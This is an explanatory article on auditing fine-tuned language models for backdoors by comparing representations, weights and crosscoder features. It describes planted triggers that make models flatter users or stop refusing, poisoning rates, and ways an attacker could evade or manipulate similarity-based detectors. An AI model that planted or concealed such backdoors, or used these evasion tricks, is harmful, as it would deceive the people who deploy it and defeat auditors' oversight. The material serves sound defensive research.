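# Finding the altered model in a group of related models by comparing their representations and weights

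## The problem: many related models, one of them altered

Developers usually make a language model by taking an existing one, the base model, and training it further on a smaller dataset of their own choosing, which is called fine-tuning. A popular base model has thousands of fine-tuned versions, and they share most of their inner workings. An auditor who suspects that one of them has a hidden problem can therefore look at where it differs from the others, instead of inspecting billions of numbers with nothing to compare them to. Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it with the diff tools of software engineering, which let a programmer review the fifty lines that changed and skip the other million. The analogy is not exact, because fine-tuning can change nearly every number in a model by a small amount, which leaves no short list of changes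 to review.

Suppose a company has bought thirty fine-tunes of one open base model from different contractors. Most of them answer customers' questions in English. Twenty-nine are clean, including an unusual one trained on Portuguese medical leaflets. The thirtieth has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose it is the backdoor that Khilar (2026) trained into small models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the same question, it agrees that the capital is Quito. The auditor has the thirty models and the base model. She does not know the trigger phrase, that the misbehaviour is flattery rather than, say, sabotaged code, or whether any of the models has a backdoor at all.

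### Where such groups come from

Public model hubs are the obvious source of related models. The largest, Hugging Face, lists 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page. More than 170,000 derive from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Constellation Research, quoting an earlier Hugging Face report, says 180 to 210 new Qwen repositories were added a day over the first seven months of 2026. Not all of these are fine-tunes. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced one IBM model through 146 derivatives and five generations. Only five of its eighteen direct children were fine-tunes; the other thirteen were quantizations, copies that keep the same weights at lower numerical precision.

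People who download these models rarely see the training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, concentrated on inspecting finished models for the same reason. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, explains that organisations often get models from vendors or open repositories and can see little or none of the training data.

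When a supplier updates a model, the version a customer trusted and its replacement form a group of at least two related models. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. Anthropic suggests, but has not shown, that a diff against the previous version might have revealed the change before release. Laboratories also produce related models during ordinary training. Running one recipe twice with different random seeds gives two models with different weights, even though nobody intended any difference. Each run also leaves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model saved during training. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists these among the things a developer can give outside evaluators. An auditor may be able to use them to learn when a change appeared.

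### What fine-tuning changes, and what a backdoor adds

A language model consists of many matrices of numbers, called its weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer the model computes a vector for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer takes a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its own contribution. After 20 layers, a token's vector is its starting value plus what the 20 layers added, which they computed from that token and the ones before it.

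Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. If W is a weight matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix in the suspect (the sibling under examination), the change is ΔW = W′ − W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. A LoRA adapter leaves W fixed and learns the change as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, so adapters are easier to train and share. The choice may affect detection, because LoRA confines the change to a few directions, while full fine-tuning can spread it over many. For this reason, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained one of their backdoors both ways in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

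Ordinary testing misses a well-made backdoor. In Khilar's models, accuracy on questions without the trigger stays at about 0.88, the same as it would be without the backdoor, but with the trigger the model follows the user's wrong suggestion nearly every time. Guessing the phrase is hopeless, because "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model whose trigger is a subject, classical music. It mentions whales in 79% of its answers to new questions on that subject and in 2% of its other answers.

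Researchers deliberately train models like these, called model organisms, to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can test whether a detector works. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained a clean control for each configuration on the same data minus the poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a stricter control, a model trained to answer the same prompts normally even with the trigger included. The weakness of model organisms is that they are often easy to detect. In the whale models and their companions, between 20% and 50% of the training rows carried the backdoor, while a real attacker might hide a far smaller share inside a large, legitimate fine-tune. The share is 10% for most ToxScreen models, and 5% or 1% for some.

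Researchers can use the organisms and controls to count a detector's errors. The detector gives each model a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of altered models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so papers often also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

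In a group of thirty models with one backdoored, a false positive rate of 5% means that the detector flags one or two clean models on average. An AUC of 0.9 means that, on average, about three of the twenty-nine clean models score higher than the backdoored one. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged models that really are altered, also depends on the base rate, which here is one in thirty.

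### Changed, unusual, harmful

Many claims of detection run together three questions: what changed from the base, which sibling is unusual, and whether the unusual thing is harmful.

Every fine-tune changes the base model, so comparing a model with its base always reveals a difference, but that difference can be of little use. For two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base, Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight change ΔW acts on it. The two rankings correlated at 0.78. Most of what such a ranking picks up therefore reflects the base model, whose geometry pushes every fine-tune along similar directions. An auditor who compared each of the thirty models with the base in this way would get thirty lists with much the same tokens near the top, and the real trigger would be hard to pick out in the altered model's list.

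To find out which sibling is unusual, she has to compare the changes with one another, usually by measuring how far each suspect lies from a few siblings she believes to be clean, which serve as reference models. Siblings seem to be the natural comparison, since Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. But they measured this on tags, licences and other metadata, so it is only a hint about weights. Even a perfect measure of how unusual each model is would not settle which one was altered, because the Portuguese medical model may well be the strangest of the thirty and it is not the altered one.

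Subtracting one model from another cannot show whether an unusual difference is harmful. Petrowitsch and colleagues demonstrate this with controls. One of their methods ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned model learned to react to each token. For a model trained to stop refusing requests when the word "BadMagic" appears, the method put the trigger at the top of the list. But it also ranked the word high for the control, a model that was trained on text containing "BadMagic" and learned not to react to it. For the LoRA version of this backdoor, none of the methods they compared could distinguish the backdoored model from the control. They also point out that a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably show strong reactions to the same words as a model with the whale backdoor.

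It is even harder to tell whether anyone intended a difference between models. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by itself from shortcuts in its data, such as an image classifier's habit of associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these even though nobody planted them. In the Anthropic work, researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found an internal feature that controls pro-government censorship in the Chinese model. When they suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The experiment shows what the feature does, but not whether the developers trained the behaviour in on purpose. Such a comparison can also turn up thousands of features, and perhaps only a small fraction correspond to any real risk. Somebody therefore has to check candidates one at a time, for example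 by adding the suspected trigger to clean prompts and seeing whether the suspect model's answers differ from the base model's.

### What the auditor has to hold

This kind of comparison is unsupervised, meaning the auditor needs no example of a bad model. Other methods train a classifier on many models labelled clean or poisoned. Khilar cites one such detector for LoRA adapters that required 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. To use it on the thirty models, the auditor would have to train 500 adapters. She would also have to choose which triggers and behaviours to plant in the 100 poisoned ones, without knowing which ones the altered model has.

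Clean reference models are a much smaller requirement, and Khilar's own method needs about five. If the auditor picked five references at random from the thirty models, she would have a one in six chance of including the backdoored one. She can avoid this by training the references herself from the base model, since Khilar found that they don't need to share the suspect's task.

The table sets out what each family of methods requires. "Relative" means the base or a sibling.

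| Family of methods | Models the auditor needs | Data she needs | Does the suspect run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores for whole representations | Activations of the suspect and at least one relative | Ordinary text, the same for every model | Yes |
| Crosscoders (feature dictionaries that two or more models share) | Activations of the suspect and at least one relative | A large corpus | Yes |
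| Activation differences | Activations of the suspect and the base | About ten thousand ordinary texts | Yes |
| Output differences | Next-token scores of the suspect and the base | About a thousand ordinary texts | Yes |
| Weight differences | Weights of the suspect and the base | None | Not for the difference itself |
| Weight differences scored against clean siblings | The same, plus about five clean fine-tunes | A few neutral phrases for the base | No |
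| Classifiers trained on labelled models | Weights of the suspect and hundreds of labelled models | None, for versions that read only weights | No, for those versions |
| Trigger search without a reference | The suspect alone | Prompts that test for a behaviour named in advance | Yes, many times |

The methods differ in data and compute requirements more than the table shows. Khilar estimates that a crosscoder needs around a hundred million paired tokens and tens of GPU-hours, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues' activation comparison needs only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 texts. Khilar also avoids ever running the suspect model, on the grounds that it is untrusted software. The danger of running it seems modest if the model only produces text inside a sealed machine. The better reason to examine the weights is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so running the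 suspect on such text may reveal nothing.

The company in the example owns its thirty models, but many auditors have less access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that an auditor's access determines which methods they can use. Weight differencing and activation analysis both require white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators of the leading companies' systems often get only black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs. Even comparing next-token scores requires slightly more than that. So when a supplier updates a closed model, its own staff can use every method in the table, while its customers can do little more than compare answers.

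Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a trusted clean reference, so their defender works from the suspect's weights and a known behaviour of concern. Their objection is weaker for fine-tunes of a public base, because the defender can download the base. But somebody still has to vouch for it. If the base carried a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all thirty models would inherit it, and it would cancel out of every subtraction.

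## Similarity scores for whole representations

The simplest way to compare two of the company's thirty models is to run the same texts through both and measure how alike their activations are. The auditor chooses a layer and a set of texts, her probe inputs, and records one activation vector from each model per probe input, typically the one at the last token. She stacks the first model's vectors as the rows of a matrix X, so that each column holds one feature (one of the numbers in the vector). She stacks the second model's vectors in the same order in a matrix Y. She then centres both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.

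Comparing X and Y entry by entry only works if each column means the same thing in both models. This is roughly true of fine-tunes of one base, which start from the same weights, but not of models trained from different random seeds, which can learn the same distinctions and store them in a different order or along rotated directions. A similarity score avoids this problem by comparing the geometry of the probes, meaning which texts each model places close together or far apart.

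### Centred kernel alignment

The usual score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. For each model they take the dot product of every pair of probes, which gives a table with a row and a column for every probe. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. In its linear form the calculation reduces to

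CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||²_F / (||XᵀX||_F ||YᵀY||_F)

where ||·||_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In an example with four probes and two features, the first model gives the probes the values (1, 1, −1, −1) on one feature and (1, −1, 1, −1) on the other, so they form the corners of a square. The second model has the same values on the first feature but half the values on the second, which turns the square into a rectangle. XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are then diagonal matrices with diagonal entries (4, 4), (4, 1) and (4, 2). The numerator is 16 + 4 = 20 and the denominator is √32 × √17 ≈ 23.3, so CKA is about 0.857. If the second model instead rotated the square by any angle, or doubled both features, CKA would be exactly 1. Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect CKA because neither changes the shape that the probes form.

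### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It finds the weighted combination of X's features and the weighted combination of Y's features that correlate most strongly across the probes, then the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Stretching one feature doesn't affect the result, so the square and the rectangle get a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this permissiveness makes the score meaningless when a layer has at least as many features as there are probes, because any two full-rank representations then get a perfect score. CCA with a thousand probes is therefore meaningless for a language model with 4,096 features per layer.

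They also trained ten image networks of the same design from different seeds and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while no version of CCA did so more than 15.1% of the time. On transformers, however, every measure did reasonably well. Matching layers is also a much coarser task than finding one odd fine-tune among thirty.

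Orthogonal Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after one model's cloud of probes is rotated to lie as close as possible to the other's. The squared distance is ||X||²_F + ||Y||²_F − 2||XᵀY||_*, where ||·||_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) first scale each matrix to norm 1, so the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. The square and the rectangle are then about 0.10 apart, and a rotated square is at distance 0. According to the survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Procrustes, unlike CKA, is a true distance in the mathematical sense. This matters if the auditor wants to cluster the models.

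### From pairwise scores to an outlier

For thirty models, the auditor computes a distance for each of the 435 pairs, either 1 − CKA or Procrustes, and enters it in a 30 by 30 matrix. Each model's outlier score is its median distance to the other twenty-nine. The median is safer than the mean because one very strange model would raise every other model's mean distance but would hardly change the medians.

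She still needs a threshold. For a robust one, she can take the median of the thirty scores and measure how far each score lies from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation. Multiplying it by about 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and she might flag any model that scores more than three of these scaled deviations above the median. Suppose the median is 0.010 and the median absolute deviation is 0.002. The threshold is then about 0.019. If the model trained on Portuguese medical leaflets scores 0.060 and the backdoored one scores 0.011, she flags the wrong model.

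This procedure resembles how federated learning servers reject outlying updates. It assumes that most of the group is clean and that the clean models form a single cluster. If one contractor supplied eight of the thirty models and used its own training recipe, all eight could exceed the threshold. Harmless choices of training data do change CKA scores. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared the original Llama-3-8B with versions post-trained on data augmented for different parts of speech. At the final layer, the models with verb augmentation stayed closest to the original, and those with augmentation for every part of speech moved furthest from it. Of the corpora tested, arXiv text produced the greatest average divergence.

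*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measured CKA between pre-trained and fine-tuned models at every layer and found the largest changes in the later ones. An auditor who looks only at late layers will therefore see many changes from ordinary fine-tuning along with any suspicious ones.

### Why one number can miss a narrow change

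A backdoor may occupy only a few directions in the activations, and CKA gives very little weight to directions with low variance. In the four-probe example, if the second feature is a tenth the size of the first in one model and missing from the other, CKA is 0.99995. The squared Procrustes distance is about 0.01, which is small, but about 200 times 1 − CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains that, in general, CKA depends on the square of the changed component's variance, whereas a close relative of Procrustes depends on the variance itself.

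Ding and colleagues measured how much this matters in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, until each measure showed a bigger difference than it shows between two models trained from different seeds. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that read sentiment from the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes passed it at about 85% and a weighted version of CCA at about 55%. That version of CCA would miss fewer changes, but it would also give the auditor more false alarms because it reacts strongly to the random seed.

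The change may also affect only a few probes. If one text in a thousand contains the trigger, only one row and one column of the table of dot products change, or 1,999 entries out of a million. Unless the trigger shifts that text's representation very far, the average barely changes.

If no probe contains the trigger, a backdoored suspect's representations can match the base model's on every probe, giving a CKA of 1. Petrowitsch and colleagues show that an attacker can train for this by penalising differences between the fine-tuned and base models on clean inputs.

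An attacker can also manipulate the score directly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how Davari and colleagues changed CKA almost at will by shifting a subset of the points, without changing the network's behavior. Even without tampering, the score does not show which concept changed. Crosscoders are meant to identify it.

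### High scores between unrelated models

CKA can also be high for two unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 probes and 8,192 features. Random vectors with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each set's table of dot products is close to zero except on the diagonal, which holds each probe's dot product with itself. Both tables have this diagonal, which makes the score high. For random data of this kind, CKA is roughly d / (d + n), with d features and n probes.

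An unbiased version of the formula, which sets the diagonals to zero, corrects this and reduced Tang and colleagues' score to 0.001. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had already used it to compute CKA in small batches. Using more probes also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models stabilized at about 10,000 images.

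Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction for chance similarity that works with any similarity measure. They repeatedly shuffle the rows of Y, so that each probe in one model is paired with a random probe in the other, and recompute the score each time. They count the representations as similar only if the unshuffled score is above nearly all the shuffled ones. They apply the same shuffling to the best match over all pairs of layers, because the maximum of many chance scores is high, and two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs.

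These corrections do not show whether a suspect lies further away than clean siblings normally do, which is what the auditor needs to know. They only compare the score with one from randomly paired probes, and any two fine-tunes of one base would easily score higher than that.

Unrelated language models still look similar after the bias is removed. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models from families including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80 after the correction. When they replaced the weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training seems to account for much of the similarity. Gröger and colleagues, by contrast, found that apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappears after calibration. The two results need not conflict, because Gröger and colleagues compared models of different modalities,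 such as vision and language, rather than language models with one another.

### Lie Detector: searching for the right probe

If a backdoor has no effect on ordinary inputs, the auditor can try to find an input that activates it. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a customer who sends the same training task to two independent providers, either of whom may have poisoned the data. The customer supplies a clean dataset and gets back two models.

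The first step is to search for a trigger. Using about 1,000 clean samples, an optimiser learns a mask, which selects the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern to write there. The resulting patch should be small, push a model towards a target output, and make the two models' activations less similar, as measured by CKA. (The formula as printed would make them more similar, so a sign is presumably wrong.) Wang and colleagues compute CKA at the fourth layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, because clean and backdoored models differ most there. The score at that layer is 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones, compared with 0.974 and 0.945 at the first layer.

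Some patches fool clean models, so a successful patch does not prove there is a backdoor. In the second step, the customer therefore fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data and tries the patch again. Training on clean data tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so the customer flags the model if the patch's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points.

| Model | Clean and backdoored models per attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
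|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 20 and 20 | 97.5–100% | 0–5% |
| CLIP (matches images to text) | 10 and 10 | 90–100% | 0–5% |
| LLaVA (answers questions about images) | 10 and 10 | 90–95% | 0–10% |

In a separate comparison across six architectures, the trigger search alone had false positive rates of 10% to 30%. Adding the fine-tuning step cut them to zero without losing any detections.

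These results are strong, but the samples are small. Even if a detector flags none of twenty clean models, its actual false positive rate could be nearly 14% at 95% confidence, or about four false alarms among the auditor's twenty-nine clean models. The second step also depends on the backdoor being fragile. As Petrowitsch and colleagues note, some language-model backdoors survive standard safety training, and a model with one of those could pass.

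The method is even harder to apply to the thirty fine-tunes, because a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" consists of discrete tokens, which an optimiser cannot adjust smoothly as it can pixels. LLaVA produces text, but the trigger in those tests is still a patch on an image. For models that generate text, the search also uses the attacker's target output, which the auditor does not know.

Higher CKA between two models does not necessarily imply closer agreement in behaviour, though Wang and colleagues justify the use of CKA with what they call a theorem that it does. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that similar activations and similar outputs need not occur together, because two models can behave alike with different activations, and a high score on one set of inputs may not hold on others.

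### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Some evidence suggests that models' activations on ordinary text can reveal differences in how they behave on other text. Ding and colleagues compared 100 fine-tunes of a single BERT model that differed only in their random seed. All were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. On pairs where the second sentence shares the first's words but does not follow from it, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues measured the distance between each model's activations and those of the most accurate model, using only ordinary sentences. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy on the difficult pairs was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. When the pretraining seed also varied, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25 on either of two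 other tests.

That is encouraging for models derived from the same base, but a backdoor is harder to detect. A model that relies on shared words probably does so on many ordinary sentences, so its activations could differ on many of them. But a backdoored model may need to differ only when the input contains the trigger.

Developers also use CKA for fingerprinting, which means checking whether a suspect model descends from a particular model. A good fingerprint should survive fine-tuning, so it is poorly suited to an auditor looking for an altered model among related ones. In *AttnDiff* (2026), which applies CKA to patterns of attention, eleven fine-tuned, pruned and merged descendants of Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.9937 to the original. Tang and colleagues tested several fingerprints on 56 models from seven families. REEF, which applies CKA to activations, classified all of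 them as related, including the unrelated ones. Their own method, which records how strongly each layer changes the activations, classified every model correctly. It also gave scores close to 1 to six fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, including CodeLlama, which had extensive further training on code. The method could confirm that all thirty models come from the base their suppliers named, but a backdoor would hardly change the scores.

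*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) matches the residual streams of two models on benign text, then treats any remaining difference on a new prompt as a sign of something hidden. This avoids averaging over all the probes, and it does not require the suspect's exact base model. But the method scores prompts rather than models, and the score is highest on the trigger and on text with a related meaning, so the auditor still has to include some of that text among her prompts.

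## How a crosscoder matches features between two models

CKA cannot show which concept separates two models. Researchers look for concepts inside a single model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, ideally stands for one concept, such as French text or a request for dangerous advice.

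If the auditor trained a separate dictionary for each model, she would have to work out which latents correspond, because training puts them in no particular order. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once.

### From paired activations to model-specific latents

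The auditor runs the same text through the base model and the suspect. At each token she records the activation from the same layer of both, h for the base and h′ for the suspect. The crosscoder's encoder reads the pair and computes one activation for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j · h + e′_j · h′ + b_j)

Here e_j and e′_j are learned vectors, b_j is a learned number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of latent activations:

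ĥ = Σ_j f_j d_j + c  and  ĥ′ = Σ_j f_j d′_j + c′

A latent therefore fires equally strongly for both models, but the vector it contributes, d_j or d′_j, can differ. Training minimises

||h − ĥ||² + ||h′ − ĥ′||² + λ Σ_j f_j (||d_j|| + ||d′_j||)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty, which keeps most latents at zero on any token. It includes the decoder lengths because training could otherwise shrink every f_j and lengthen the decoder vectors to compensate, which would lower the penalty without setting more latents to zero.

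Using the sum of the two decoder lengths in the penalty also pushes latents towards belonging to one model. Suppose a latent has a decoder of length 1 in the suspect. Giving it a decoder of length 0.1 in the base raises the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, that length would rise by only 0.005, so there would be little pressure to remove the small base decoder.

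After training, the auditor compares the two decoder lengths of each latent:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (||d′_j|| − ||d_j||) / max(||d_j||, ||d′_j||)]

A value of 0.5 means the two decoders are equally long, 1 means the base decoder is zero, and 0 means the suspect's decoder is zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count a latent as shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and fine-tune-only if it is at least 0.9. A fine-tune-only latent therefore has a base decoder at most a fifth as long as its decoder in the fine-tuned model.

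Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. For most shared latents, the two decoder vectors pointed in almost the same direction. For a few thousand, the vectors were unrelated or even opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts differently from the base model. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

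An open replication soon followed on Google's Gemma-2 2B and its chat version. Its crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half from a general text corpus and half from chat logs. The three clusters appeared again, with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base. Minder and colleagues later applied their own cut-offs to the same crosscoder and counted 265 and 98. At the time of the replication, the chat-specific latents seemed to be concepts that the model had learned during chat training.

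### Why most "new" latents were not new

Minder and colleagues then trained a larger crosscoder on the same two models, with 73,728 latents and 100 million tokens. It produced 3,176 fine-tune-only latents, many of them hard to interpret. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one in two ways.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent fires with f = 1 whenever a concept is present, and the concept has strength 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base. Let λ be 0.6. The loss for a base decoder of length n is then (0.3 − n)² + 0.6n, which simplifies to 0.09 + n² and is smallest when n is zero. The loss for the fine-tuned model's decoder is (1 − n)² + 0.6n, which is smallest at n = 0.7. The trained crosscoder therefore has decoder lengths of 0 and 0.7, and Δ is exactly 1. The true strengths would have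 given 0.85, below the cut-off for a fine-tune-only latent. The crosscoder leaves the base model's part of the concept in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a concept in both models but uses a different latent for each. If the concept has strength 1 in each model, one shared latent with two decoders of length 1 incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1). A base-only latent and a fine-tune-only latent that fire together incur λ × 1 each, which adds up to the same penalty. The reconstruction is also the same, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

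Splitting a concept into two latents, one exclusive to each model, can even save space in the dictionary. If the concept sometimes appears in both models and sometimes in only one, an accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared cases and one for each model's own cases. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs, in which a base-only and a fine-tune-only latent had nearly parallel decoder vectors. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. Some of these pairs reflect a real difference between the models, but only in when they use a concept that both have.

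### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To check a supposedly new latent, the auditor can ignore the base decoder and look for the concept directly in the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues call this latent scaling. They take the latent's direction in the fine-tuned model, d′_j, and find the multiple β that best fits the base activations over many tokens, by minimising Σ_i ||β f_j(x_i) d′_j − h(x_i)||². The solution has a closed form:

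β = Σ_i f_j(x_i) (d′_j · h(x_i)) / (||d′_j||² Σ_i f_j(x_i)²)

They do the same with the fine-tuned model's activations to get β′, and take the ratio ν = β/β′. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The ratio is 0.3 in the shrinkage example and 1 in the decoupling example, although the decoder test labels both latents as new.

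Fitting the latent separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and to the reconstruction error also helps distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, whereas decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, because other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the fine-tuned model only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

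BatchTopK, an existing method for sparse autoencoders, prevents most of the false latents that latent scaling finds after training. For a batch of n tokens, it computes f_j (||d_j|| + ||d′_j||) for every latent on every token, keeps the n × k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Since this limits the number of active latents, the loss no longer needs a penalty on their size. In the shrinkage example, the base decoder can therefore keep its length of 0.3. In the decoupling example, two exclusive latents take up two of the n × k places, while a shared latent would take up one.

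Minder and colleagues compared both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. In the table, a fine-tune-only latent counts as false if its ratio ν is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tune-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tune-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
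| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B chat, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

BatchTopK also found more latents that really were specific to the chat model. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 had both ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK, but only 13 did with L1. Several of the BatchTopK latents had clear meanings, such as questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, and different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the 134 BatchTopK latents fired mainly on the formatting markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

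To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how closely the predictions matched those of the real chat model. Near the start of an answer, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ did no better than those with a low Δ. An auditor can therefore use the decoder test with BatchTopK but has to check every latent by scaling with an L1 crosscoder.

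BatchTopK may have its own drawback. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found it in dictionaries trained on single models. In many language models, a few enormous activation values put most of the variance along one direction. An L1 penalty favours latents that point along this direction, but with BatchTopK many combinations of latents can reconstruct it equally well, and each training run arrives at a different one. In the five worst-affected models, between 10% and 33% of the 50 most important BatchTopK latents reappeared after retraining with a different seed, compared with at least 96% under an L1 penalty. Gemma-2 2B was much less affected, at about 73%, so the problem may not have appeared in most of Minder and colleagues' work. An auditor could guard against it by training the crosscoder twice and trusting only the latents that appear both times.

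### Why exclusive latents mix several meanings

Even a latent that is truly exclusive to one model can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that exclusive latents in Anthropic's crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated subjects.

They suggest that this happens because features compete for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once per model, but it also reduces the reconstruction error in both. If the reduction in error outweighs the penalty, sharing the latent doubles the net benefit. When latents are scarce, the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it explains a lot of activation in its own model, which it can do by covering several concepts at once.

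Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features. The exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but not when there were 450 true features and 4,096 latents. Real language models probably contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so they should resemble the first case.

Their remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for what the models have in common. These latents were forced to have identical decoders in both models, and their sparsity penalty was only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one. They could therefore fire often and absorb much of the shared activity, which left more room for the other latents. Exclusive latents then fired about as rarely as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single meaning.

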